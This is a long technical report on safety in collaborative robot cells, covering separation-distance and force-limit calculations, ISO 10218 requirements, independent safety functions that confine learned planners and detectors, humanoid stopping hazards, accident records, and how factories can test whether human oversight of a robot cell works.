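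S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Z

- Sh is how far the person moves towards the robot while the system reacts and the robot brakes.
- Sr is how far the robot moves while the system reacts.
- Ss is how far the robot moves while braking.
- C is how far a body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- Z is the uncertainty in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Hartmann and colleagues note that the calculation is now in a binding annex of ISO 10218-2.

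Suppose a person walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards them at 1 m/s. The system takes 0.1 s to react, and the arm then takes 0.3 s to stop, travelling 0.15 m as it does. Intrusion and measurement error together add 0.2 m to the required separation.

Sh = 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m

Sr = 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m

S = 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 m

More than half of the distance comes from the person's own movement, so better brakes help mainly by reducing the time the person has to walk before the robot stops.

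If the cell has no sensor, the person must notice the danger and press a stop button. Assuming that takes 1 s, Sh rises to 2.24 m and Sr to 1.10 m, and the required distance becomes 3.69 m. Even someone who needed only 0.25 s would still have to be 1.74 m away.

An integrator can also use the rule in reverse, to find the highest speed that is safe at a given distance, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) does. With the same walking speed, braking and allowances, and a maximum of 1 m/s, the results are:

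| Distance from person to arm | Highest speed with an automatic stop | Highest speed if the person must press stop |
|---|---|---|
| 3.69 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 2.50 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.33 m/s |
| 1.09 m | 1.0 m/s | No movement |
| 0.70 m | 0.52 m/s | No movement |
| 0.50 m | 0.23 m/s | No movement |
| 0.36 m | No movement | No movement |

If the worker's safety depended on the stop button, the arm couldn't move while the worker was closer than 1.96 m, so they couldn't share a bench. At close range, the automatic function has to protect the worker.

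Integrators often use simpler rules than a continuous calculation. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells where a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The arm runs at full speed while both fields are empty. As a person crosses the warning field, the arm slows linearly, stopping when they reach the edge of the protective field. The study also proposes new field sizes based on camera recordings of where people usually stand. This could free unused floor space, but the fields must still protect someone who steps where nobody normally goes.

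A separation distance that was long enough when the robot cell was new can become too short. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) works through a case in which reaction time increases by 60 ms, braking deceleration falls to 1.2 m/s² and position uncertainty grows by 0.10 m. The required distance rises by 0.956 m to about 2.86 m, with weaker braking accounting for 0.70 m of the increase. A worker standing 2.0 m away had about 10 cm to spare before these changes and is now 86 cm too close. A safety function that still used the old values would not stop the arm.

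### Protective stop, emergency stop and enabling device

A sensor or other safety function triggers a *protective stop* automatically. A person triggers an *emergency stop* by pressing a button, and it ends all hazardous movement in the machine. An *enabling device* allows movement only while someone holds it. Many have three positions and allow movement only in the middle one, so the robot stops whether a startled person lets go or clenches their hand.

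These functions also have different reliability targets. Engineers grade safety functions from performance level a to e by how rarely they fail dangerously. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists the default as level d for the protective stop and the enabling function, but only level c for the emergency stop. Designers may use other levels if they carry out a more comprehensive risk assessment.

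The emergency stop button can reasonably have less demanding requirements than the protective function. In the example cell, the protective function may act hundreds of times in a shift, and the worker might discover a failure only when the arm hits them. The emergency stop is a backup for trouble that no sensor measures, such as a burning smell, a wobbling gripper or a colleague's sleeve caught in the conveyor. It can also limit an injury that has already begun.

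The two kinds of stop also differ in how the arm restarts. With separation monitoring, the arm can resume by itself once the person has moved away, but after an emergency stop, someone has to reset the system first.

The 2025 edition also requires a *normal stop* for situations such as the end of a shift. IBF Solutions explains that this should discourage people from using the emergency stop as an off switch.

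### When the arm may touch the worker

The table's figures are for a walking person, but a worker at a bench mostly moves their hands. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards, uses a speed of 2 m/s for a reaching hand. With the same reaction time and allowances, the robot arm would have to be stationary whenever a hand was within 0.4 m. If the hand and the arm must both be moving while closer than that, the integrator needs power and force limiting.

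EU-OSHA points out that this method usually needs contact with a person to trigger the protective stop, so the arm has to be harmless before it stops. The limits depend on the kind of contact. In *quasi-static* contact, the arm clamps a body part that can't move away, such as a finger against a housing. In *transient* contact, it pushes a body part that can recoil.

ISO/TS 15066 set limits for 29 regions of the body based on when contact begins to hurt, and Hartmann and colleagues report that the new edition kept those values. The limit for clamping is 140 newtons on a hand or finger, about the weight of a 14-kilogram object, and 65 newtons on the face. For a brief impact on a hand that can recoil, the limit is 280 newtons. The new edition also calls for a specific risk assessment of contact with the face or head.

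Pressure has separate limits from force, because a force that is tolerable from a padded arm can cut if it comes from the edge of a shaft. An arm that passes the force test while holding a smooth housing might therefore fail the pressure test while holding a shaft. Integrators can round edges, enlarge the contact surface or add soft covers, but they can't pad a part that has to fit into a gearbox.

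An integrator can turn a force limit into a speed limit by treating the body part as a spring that absorbs the energy of the impact:

½μv² = F² ÷ 2k, so v = F ÷ √(μk)

Here *v* is the maximum allowed speed, *F* is the force limit and *k* is the stiffness of the body part. The value *μ* combines the effective masses of the robot and the body part: 1/μ = 1/m(robot) + 1/m(body).

For example, a robot arm might have an effective mass of 10 kg and a force limit of 280 newtons. If it could hit a hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, it may move at up to about 1.4 m/s. If it could hit a chest with an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, it may move at up to about 0.6 m/s. The chest is softer, but it doesn't move out of the way as a hand does. The calculation doesn't apply to a clamped hand, which can't move away while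 the motors keep pushing.

Because such models simplify the body, the new edition also requires integrators to measure force and pressure in the actual application. Hartmann and colleagues expect this to raise engineering costs and perhaps slow the spread of collaborative robots where people don't need to share the space. They suggest using simulation first to identify the most dangerous contact points, which could reduce the number of physical tests. For faster work, they think separation monitoring or an ordinary barrier is often better.

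Very weak robots, known as Class I, have lighter requirements. They have a moving mass of at most 10 kg, a force of at most 50 newtons and a speed of at most 0.25 m/s. Their safety functions need to reach only performance level b.

### Confining software that nobody can fully check

The integrator can do all of these calculations without knowing why the arm moves as it does. A learned planner can therefore propose any path, provided that a simpler safety function can override it. In the example cell, the safety function slows the arm near the worker's hand, whatever path the vision system has led it to take.

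A more refined version of this arrangement corrects the robot's movement instead of only halting it. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses a mathematical filter between the planner and the motors. The filter predicts how close the person and the robot would come if the robot began to brake. It then limits the robot to movements that keep that distance above the minimum. The prediction assumes that the person's acceleration towards the robot stays constant while it brakes. Real people move more jerkily, and the study relies on the margin C to cover the difference, so the guarantee holds only if that margin is large enough.

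The arrangement works only if the safety function is independent of the planner, has priority over it and has settings the planner can't change. The 2025 edition helps with the last condition by requiring protection against unauthorised changes to safety settings and checksums that show whether anyone has altered them. A confining function guards only against what it measures, so a distance limit can't stop the robot from dropping a shaft.

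ISO and the electrotechnical standards body IEC described this approach in a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems*. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. The report covers ordinary safety functions that keep AI-controlled equipment safe, AI inside a safety function, and AI used to develop one. It also divides AI into three categories: AI that developers can assess with existing safety standards, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods are known. As a technical report, it sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, as a technical specification, which can set requirements.

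### When the person detector is itself learned

If the integrator replaces the laser scanner with cameras and a trained detector, the safeguard that confines the learned software is itself learned software. The separation formula still gives 1.09 m, but this distance protects only people the system detects.

Engineers can learn little about that failure from the usual reliability figures, which cover how often components break down, what share of dangerous faults the system detects and whether one cause could disable two channels at once. A detector that has never learned to recognise dark gloves can miss them every time even though all its components work, and a second identical detector would probably miss them too.

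Testing alone is a slow way to show that a system meets performance level d, which permits fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. A manufacturer would need about three million hours of operation without a dangerous failure to support that claim with 95% confidence. That would take about 340 years with a single robot cell running day and night, or about six months with a thousand cells working 16 hours a day. The result would apply only to the software version tested and to similar lighting, clothing and tasks, so an update or a new type of glove could invalidate it.

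A safer design keeps the scanner and allows the learned camera detector only to slow the robot. A scanner that monitors a horizontal plane near the floor detects a worker's legs but not an arm stretched over the bench, which a camera might recognise. If the camera detector misses the arm, the worker is no worse off than with the scanner alone. However, the integrator gives up some of the commercial benefit because it can't use the detector to justify higher speeds or smaller distances between the robot and the worker.

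### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is often safe, but if the arm has clamped a worker's hand against a housing, stopping and holding position keeps the hand trapped. EU-OSHA therefore mentions that the arm may reverse after contact so that the person can free themselves. Reversing can also be unsafe, since the arm may hit the worker's other hand on the way back. Both parts of ISO 10218 also have clauses on moving a robot without drive power, which matters if the power fails while someone is trapped.

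A held load creates the opposite problem, because cutting the power may open the gripper or let the arm sink. Hartmann and colleagues report that robot makers must now ensure that the arm holds a safe position in a power failure. A normal stop must not accidentally release the load either. For the example cell, the integrator should choose a gripper that stays closed without power and work out how to open it if it has closed on a finger.

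Cutting the power to a walking humanoid causes a new hazard, because the robot falls over. Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens examine this problem in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026). Conventional machines are "fail-passive", meaning they become safe when they lose power. A humanoid has to keep balancing, so its safe state depends on working motors, sensors and software.

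Ding and colleagues built a cell in which a small humanoid, the Unitree G1, moved cubes between two stations. A light curtain guarded the open side, and a safety controller sent the stop command by radio. Engineers can use established methods to assess everything up to that command. In a comparable conventional system, two switches then cut the power, with an estimated 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours. The humanoid had only balancing software in place of those switches, and nobody has established a failure rate for that software.

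Stopping quickly can knock the robot over. If the command comes while one foot is in the air, the robot first has to put that foot down, so the stopping time depends on where it is in its stride. Ding and colleagues measured stopping times of 0.3 to 1.0 s and estimated a worst case of about 1.1 s including detection and transmission. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.76 m in 1.1 s, and the gap closes faster if the robot is walking towards them.

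When the researchers deliberately cut the radio link, the robot stopped without losing its balance in all 12 trials. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a robot that falls in one of every five stops would still pass 12 trials about 7% of the time. In a separate study, three of the researchers and others trained a monitor that predicts whether a humanoid can still stop safely and intervenes before it loses that ability. Ding and colleagues think this can reduce the risk, but it gives a degree of confidence, not a guarantee that anyone could certify. For now, they recommend limiting the robot's walking speed and physically protecting people in case it falls.

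Existing standards don't solve the problem. The engineers' association IEEE (2025) found that most of them assume a robot is either fixed in place or stable when stationary. ISO 10218-2 excludes the hazards of mobility. According to BSI, the standard for driverless trucks also excludes self-balancing machines, although companies already use such machines.

ISO is drafting a dedicated standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that actively keep their balance on legs or wheels. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, an article by Novanta, which takes part in the drafting. Publication is therefore unlikely before mid-2028. By June 2026 the text had become a committee draft, which ISO's experts review before a wider vote. DIN lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

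### Is automatic protection a form of human control?

People decide beforehand what will happen in the 0.4 s between detection and standstill, when nobody is making decisions. One view is that this is human control exercised in advance. An engineer chose the distance that triggers the stop because a worker has reason not to be hit, and the arm responds to that reason more reliably than it would if a worker had to press a button. Baum and Laux would call this anticipatory correction, provided that someone keeps revising the setting. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that people can exercise control from a distance and in advance.

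The other answer is that this stretches the word "control" too far. A fence also does what an engineer intended, but few people would say that the engineer controls the machine behind it. Article 36 made a similar point about weapons. Somebody always sets some parameters, so setting them isn't enough to count as control. The engineer may never have met the worker whose hand is at risk, and a committee chose the contact limits. The worker usually can't change those limits or the engineer's choices.

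The case for calling a safety setting human control is stronger when someone understands the setting and keeps checking it. An engineer who remeasures the brakes and increases the separation distance when they weaken is still directing what the arm does near people. The case is weaker for a learned detector, even if an engineer checks it regularly, because the engineer can decide how the arm responds to a detected hand but may be unable to predict whether the detector will detect a hand in a dark glove.

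## What is left for people to oversee on the factory floor, and can they do it?

In the example cell, the safety function slows or stops the arm sooner than the worker could. People still have to decide beforehand what the arm may do, deal during operation with problems that no sensor measures, and check afterwards that the cell is still as safe as it was on its first day.

### Before, during and after a shift

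Before the cell starts, the integrator chooses the arm's top speed, the zones in which it slows and the parts it may carry near a person. The employer knows things the integrator doesn't, such as which gloves the workers wear and whether anyone works alone at night. EU-OSHA advises employers to agree in advance who may program, operate and maintain the robot, and who supervises it. In the talk *Mensch-Roboter-Kollaboration*, Umbreit (2019), an expert from the German accident insurer for the wood and metal trades, adds that employers should ask the integrator for the records of force and pressure measurements. They should also make sure that the arm can't reach anyone's head or neck and that its first movement is away from the worker.

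In 2021, German accident insurers also required that a system that keeps learning must not be able to make safety-critical decisions, according to *Smart but Safe* by Gesmann-Nuissl and Meyer. The example cell meets this requirement as long as the vision system only proposes paths and the safety function can override them. Whenever the software changes, someone has to confirm that this is still true.

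During the shift, the worker is the person most likely to notice a new noise, a gear that sits crooked in the gripper, or an arm that pauses where it never did before. The worker can reject a part, stop the arm or call for help. A supervisor who looks after several cells sees less of each one but can take a cell out of use or change its schedule.

Afterwards, engineers and workers' safety representatives can study logs and near misses and look for gradual changes. Umbreit points out that wear can alter the settings that safety depends on. He recommends measuring force and pressure again at the yearly inspection and after every conversion, program change or software update. Taken literally, this would mean twelve extra rounds of measurement a year for a vision system with monthly updates, and buyers should know about that cost beforehand. After an unintended collision, EU-OSHA wants the employer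 to examine the person's fitness for work and the workplace set-up.

Engineers have days or weeks for the work before and after a shift, but a worker during the shift often has only seconds to act. Clearing a fault is a particular problem because it happens mid-shift, when the machine has stopped behaving normally and somebody has to get close to it.

### Most recorded accidents happen when the routine breaks down

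More than three quarters of accidents at German industrial robot systems between 2010 and 2018 happened while someone was clearing a fault, according to Umbreit's *Industrierobotik* (2021). An earlier talk breaks down 52 severe accidents by type of work, but it combines production and faults in one category, which accounts for 77% of the cases. Maintenance and cleaning account for 10%, test operation and assembly for 9%, and set-up and other work for 4%.

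South Korean records show a similar pattern. Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, classified 369 accidents that injured operators between 2009 and 2019. Maintenance accounted for 43% and installation or preparation for 11%. The other 46% happened while the robot was operating, during abnormal jobs such as removing debris without stopping the robot properly.

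*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths. The records mention maintenance in 24 of them. Of the 17 records that describe the maintenance work, 12 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Layne also describes an investigation into the death of a worker who was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it reactivated and crushed them. Maintenance is mentioned in the records of 8 of the 19 deaths up to 2004 and 16 of the 22 after that. Better records may explain part of the increase, because the database has had much more space for descriptions since 2011.

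*An accident study in process control using the EPICEA database*, an older French study, found that only 16% of accidents with automated systems happened during normal production.

These figures may not apply to a shared bench. Most of the deaths in Layne's study appear to have involved traditional industrial robots, which usually work behind a fence. Nobody is inside the fence during normal production, so accidents happen mainly when someone goes in. The worker in the example cell is within reach of the arm all day, so a larger share of injuries could happen during routine work. The percentages also don't account for the hours people spend on each activity. Clearing faults must take up a small part of the working day, yet it accounts for many of the accidents, so an hour of it is probably much more dangerous than an hour of production.

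The figures do not mean that robots have made factories more dangerous overall. Social Europe's *Robots Boost Workplace Safety, But Only in High-tech and Well-protected Economies* reports an analysis of European data in which robots reduced injuries and deaths, partly because they took over hazardous tasks.

### Who gets hurt, and how badly

The largest American set of robot-related injury claims provides limited evidence about collaborative robots. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims and classed 75.7% of them as involving collaboration with a robot. But it used that category broadly, for work such as assembly, materials handling, quality inspection and welding, and the claims begin eleven years before the first of the standards it cites for collaborative arms. About a fifth of all the claims were for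 overexertion and similar strains, for example from lifting parts while loading a robot. The yearly number of claims fell by 51% over the period, but the study lacked the reliable employee counts needed to calculate whether the risk to each worker fell too.

Most of these injuries were minor. In 85% of cases the person needed only medical care or missed no more than a week of work, and the median claim cost $532. Six claims for permanent total disability made up about half of the $8.3 million total. A factory that judges its oversight by the number of incidents could therefore lower that number without addressing the few most serious accidents.

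Some of the injured people did not work at the machine every day. They included 56 machinery mechanics and 49 first-line supervisors, so a supervisor who walks over to deal with a problem can also be at risk. Temporary employment agencies accounted for 114 claims, 98 of them from people working in manufacturing. Gesmann-Nuissl and Meyer draw attention to outside contractors, citing a death at Volkswagen's Baunatal plant in 2015. A contractor's technician was setting up a robot inside its fence when a configuration error made it move unexpectedly and press him against a metal plate. A contractor who visits the example cell twice a year can't know how the vision system has changed since the last visit unless someone explains it.

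Severe injuries often affect the hands. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) analysed 77 severe accidents that American employers reported between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, and the main injuries were finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. The paper concludes that workplaces need guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual limbs, a need that a scanner which detects only legs doesn't meet.

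### "Unsafe behaviour" is often a design problem

Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the 369 Korean accidents directly to unsafe behaviour, such as going too close to dangerous parts. This may be accurate, but it doesn't explain why people behaved that way. If a jam takes ten seconds to clear and shutting down and restarting the cell takes five minutes, many people will reach in while the arm still has power. The factory can discipline each person who does this or make the safe procedure faster.

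Lee and colleagues also examined three risk assessments by large Korean electronics manufacturers. Together they listed 70 hazards, 46 of them mechanical, but none of the assessments covered the operator's personal or psychological condition. Three assessments are too few to represent an industry, but an assessment that leaves out fatigue and time pressure can't support a claim that an operator will stay alert enough to oversee the machine.

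Suppose a gear jams between the gripper and the housing in the example cell, and the arm stops. The worker pulls the gear out, the control system detects that the obstruction is gone, and the arm completes its movement while the worker's hand is still there. To prevent this, the arm should restart only after a deliberate reset. Umbreit says nobody should be able to reach the reset button from inside the danger zone, and whoever presses it must have a clear view of that zone. The integrator of a shared bench has to plan for this because the worker's normal place may be inside the zone.

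Enabling devices have a less obvious danger, because pressing one releases power to the robot and can let a waiting movement command take effect. For traditional robots, Layne recommends cutting all power and locking it off during non-routine work. This would also be the safest way to clear a serious jam in the example cell, if the arm holds its position and its load without power.

### How well people intervene in experiments

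People tend to check less carefully when they believe a robot has already done the checking. In an experiment by Linda Onnasch's research group, participants searched circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, while others received boards that a robot had inspected and marked. The robot was quite reliable but missed five defects. Over about 90 minutes, the participants who worked with the robot found fewer defects, according to the robotics site Robohub. Onnasch expects a greater loss of motivation on long, routine shifts with little feedback. She also notes that tracking where people look is easier than knowing whether they are taking in what they see. Camera footage of a worker facing the robot arm would therefore be weak evidence of oversight.

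People did better with errors they could feel. *Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping* tested a wearable robot that helps its user grip objects. When the robot made grasping errors, participants didn't drop significantly more objects than before, averaging no more than one per trial. Their workload didn't change significantly either, though they trusted the robot less. They were wearing the robot, so they probably noticed a slipping object at once. The worker in the example cell gets no such warning of a wrong gear and has to be looking at the right moment to catch it.

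A robot can also tell people when it has failed. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) compares three ways a robot can respond to its own mistakes. Participants mostly disliked it when the robot gave no sign of a mistake, and mostly liked it when the robot acknowledged and corrected the mistake. Opinions were divided when it acknowledged the problem and asked for help, although some people found that this made the task clearer. These findings describe how people felt and do not measure safety. One participant said that the attempts at correction made the robot seem reliable, which could be a problem if it keeps making mistakes. A robot can also announce only the failures it detects, so it would give no warning if its vision system confidently picked the wrong gear.

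Some robot cells rely on a person to handle whatever is difficult for the machine. *Development of a small batch flexible station for packaging waste sorting* describes a sorting cell that can leave hidden or unfamiliar objects to the operator. The study did not measure how often operators intervened, but that frequency matters when planning the job. Stepping in every few minutes keeps an operator in practice but may leave little time for other work. An operator who steps in twice a month may have forgotten how.

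All of these studies used laboratory tasks or prototypes, and none measured whether people prevented injuries. They are most useful for choosing what to test in a real factory.

### Two jobs at one bench

The worker in the example cell can't watch the arm and tighten bolts with equal care. The better the arm works, the less closely the worker is likely to watch it. Operators who trust a robot too much may keep using it even after it has shown signs of unreliability, according to *Human Factors Considerations and Metrics in Shared Space Human-Robot Collaboration*, a 2022 review.

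One solution is to build the check into the task by having the arm hold each gear in the worker's line of sight for a second before fitting it. With six gears in a gearbox and 240 gearboxes in an eight-hour shift, the pauses would add up to 24 minutes, or 5% of the shift. If the factory isn't willing to lose that much time, it should use a gauge instead of assuming that the worker will find the time to look.

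Being at risk gives workers reason to pay attention, but it doesn't make them good overseers. Someone with one hand trapped may not be able to reach the stop button, and pressing it may not free the hand. Umbreit treats being trapped after a safety stop as a psychological hazard too. He advises employers to ask the manufacturer for a button that releases the arm's joints, and to teach workers how to free themselves. This is especially important for people who work alone, and in EU-OSHA's survey data, working alone is associated with the use of cobots.

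### Pressure to keep the cell running

A robot running at a safe speed can keep people waiting. In the laboratory task in *Socially interactive industrial robots*, the robot took about 50 seconds at the highest speed that EU safety rules allowed, while the person could finish their part in about half that time. Managers who see people waiting have a reason to speed the robot up. Umbreit lists cycle-time problems and excessive speed where the arm could clamp someone among the faults that often occur in practice.

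The same pressure affects the decision to stop. Workers need to know that they can stop the arm without asking and without losing pay, even if nothing was wrong. The factory could count the lost minutes against the cell rather than the worker, and review needless stops only to improve the equipment. It should also look into long periods without stops, because workers may have learned that stopping the cell causes trouble.

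EU-OSHA says that an operator must be able to stop the robot with a single action. That requirement covers the equipment, but the employer also has to give operators the authority to stop the robot. A new temporary worker is unlikely to assume that they have it.

### Skills that fade and habits that form

industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial trade unions, warns that robots and AI can deskill workers and raise their cognitive load. In the example cell, a worker who hasn't picked a gear from a tray for a year may no longer recognise a slightly wrong one. Building a few gearboxes by hand each week would keep the skill alive, at some cost in output. Factories have had little guidance on which skills to preserve. The plan for a European standards workshop in 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Methods for enhancing industrial human-robot collaboration and cooperation*, says that system designers, integrators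 and owners lack a means of evaluating what skills and training operators need. The workshop set out to write a method for this and another for designing robot cells around people.

Workers and robots also adapt to each other. *Biomimetic Approach to Designing Trust-Based Robot-to-Human Object Handover* found that, in a laboratory cell, people who trusted the robot less moved their hands more slowly and gripped objects harder. The researchers then programmed the robot to change how it hands over parts according to a computed score for how far it can rely on the person. Something similar could happen unplanned at the bench. After a near miss, a wary worker might reach differently than they did in the vision system's training images, and the system's predictions might become less accurate just when the worker is most nervous. The factory can limit this by switching off continuous learning and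 having an engineer approve each new version. The worker can still adapt, so the engineer also has to watch people at work from time to time.

### Signals, training and a say in the design

EU-OSHA recommends that the start and course of a robot's movement be visible, predictable and logical. Unclear cues can lead to misunderstandings and extra mental effort, according to earlier research reviewed in *Feedback modalities in human-cobot collaboration*. In the example cell, a lamp above the arm's next tray would have to light up early enough for the worker to move a hand away. The lamp couldn't show that the arm is about to pick the wrong gear from the right tray.

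Training should cover the events that hurt people most often. In many factories, this would mean less time on normal operation and more on clearing jams, restarting the cell and freeing a trapped person. Mechanics, supervisors, contractors and temporary staff need this training as much as regular workers do.

Both EU-OSHA and industriAll Europe want employers to involve workers from the design stage onwards. The practical argument is that workers know things no log contains, such as that everyone reaches past the arm at the end of a shift. Faas and colleagues' workshops offer some support, although the participants oversaw test-grading software, not a robot. They wanted a clear role, insight into how the system reached its results, a meaningful contribution to the work, and contact with other overseers. In the example cell, five minutes at the change of shift would let one worker warn the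 next that the arm has been hesitating. There is little direct evidence that such participation prevents injuries, but it is inexpensive, and problems that workers report early are easier to fix.

### An audit of the example cell

Suppose the factory's risk assessment assigns oversight of the cell to the worker without giving further detail, and a production engineer reviews cycle times every Friday. The cell completes a gearbox every two minutes. The following table describes this arrangement, with assumed times.

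| Hazard | Overseer now | What they can see | What they can do | Time they have | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with the arm | Worker | The arm, when not looking at the bolts | Press the stop button | About 0.2 seconds | Nominal |
| Wrong part fitted | Worker | The gear on its way to the housing | Reject it, or remove it before closing the housing | 4 seconds, then another 40 | Possibly effective, but untested |
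| Drift in the vision system | Worker | Movements that each look normal | Stop the arm | Days or weeks | Nominal |
| Excessive pace | Production engineer | Average cycle times | Change the schedule | Minutes for a sudden change, weeks for a gradual one | Nominal for sudden changes, weak for gradual ones |

If a hand moving at 2 m/s and an arm moving at 1 m/s approach each other from half a metre apart, they meet in 0.17 seconds, which is too little time for even a trained worker to prevent the collision by pressing a button. The factory should relieve the worker of the duty to prevent such collisions and make an engineer responsible for checking the safety function every month and after every change. To test it, the engineer can push a dummy hand into the arm's path, first bare, then in a dark glove, then in a loose sleeve, and measure how far from the hand the arm stops.

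Workers do have a role in clearing jams and freeing trapped people, and the factory can test whether they can do both. In one drill, a trainer switches off the arm's motors and closes the gripper on a padded dummy hand, which the worker has to free one-handed. If nobody can do this alone, the factory should not leave one person alone with the cell at night. In another drill, a technician disables the arm out of the worker's sight, so that nobody can be injured, then wedges a gear in the housing to see whether the worker locks off the power before reaching in. The factory should agree on such tests with the safety representatives beforehand. If most workers reach in without locking off the power, the factory should measure how long the safe procedure takes before it orders more training.

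The worker could realistically catch a wrong gear, because there is time to check it both before and after the arm fits it. To measure how often the worker does, a technician could plant two wrong gears per shift and record their serial numbers so that quality staff can remove any the worker misses. After 50 shifts, the factory would have 100 results. It should also count the good gears the worker rejects. As with other planted errors, the catch rate will probably be higher than in normal work. The factory should use the results to judge the arrangement and not the worker, who might otherwise reject every doubtful gear to be safe. If the catch rate is too low, the factory should fit a gauge that pauses the arm when a gear has the wrong dimensions.

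The present arrangement fails to catch drift in the vision system because the worker sees one movement at a time, and drift shows up only across thousands of movements. A named engineer needs to look at the totals. One useful sign is how often the safety function stops the arm completely, since worse predictions would send the arm towards the worker's hands more often. If this normally happens 24 times a week, a count of 36 should prompt an investigation, because chance alone would produce a count that high in only about one week in 75. But a 10% rise could take around four months to stand out from normal variation.

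The engineer therefore also needs a more direct check, such as running the vision system every Monday on the same recordings of hands in all the gloves used in the factory. The safety representatives should see the results of this check, and the engineer must have authority to restore an earlier version or switch off the predictions. To test this arrangement, a colleague could load a deliberately degraded version onto the test computer, never the cell itself, and see whether the engineer notices and acts within the week.

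When the pace is too high, the worker feels the strain but can't change the schedule. Whoever can change it may not notice the problem, because the average cycle times reviewed on Friday look healthy when the worker has kept up by reaching past the robot's arm. The worker should have a button that holds back the next housing. There should also be a maximum pace agreed with the workers, and an alert to the supervisor if the software plans to exceed it. The Friday review should include a safety representative and a record of when the worker or the robot had to wait for the other. If housings regularly arrive before the worker has finished the last one, the pace is too high, even if output is on target.

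The factory could test the supervisor by putting a schedule on the planning screen that cuts the interval between housings from 120 to 100 seconds and seeing whether the supervisor blocks it. The schedule would not be sent to the cell, so no one would be rushed. The worker's button needs a test on an ordinary working day. The worker presses it, and a safety representative checks that the housing waits and then looks at the pay and performance records. If the delay has reduced the worker's bonus, the button provides only nominal oversight until the factory changes its pay rules.
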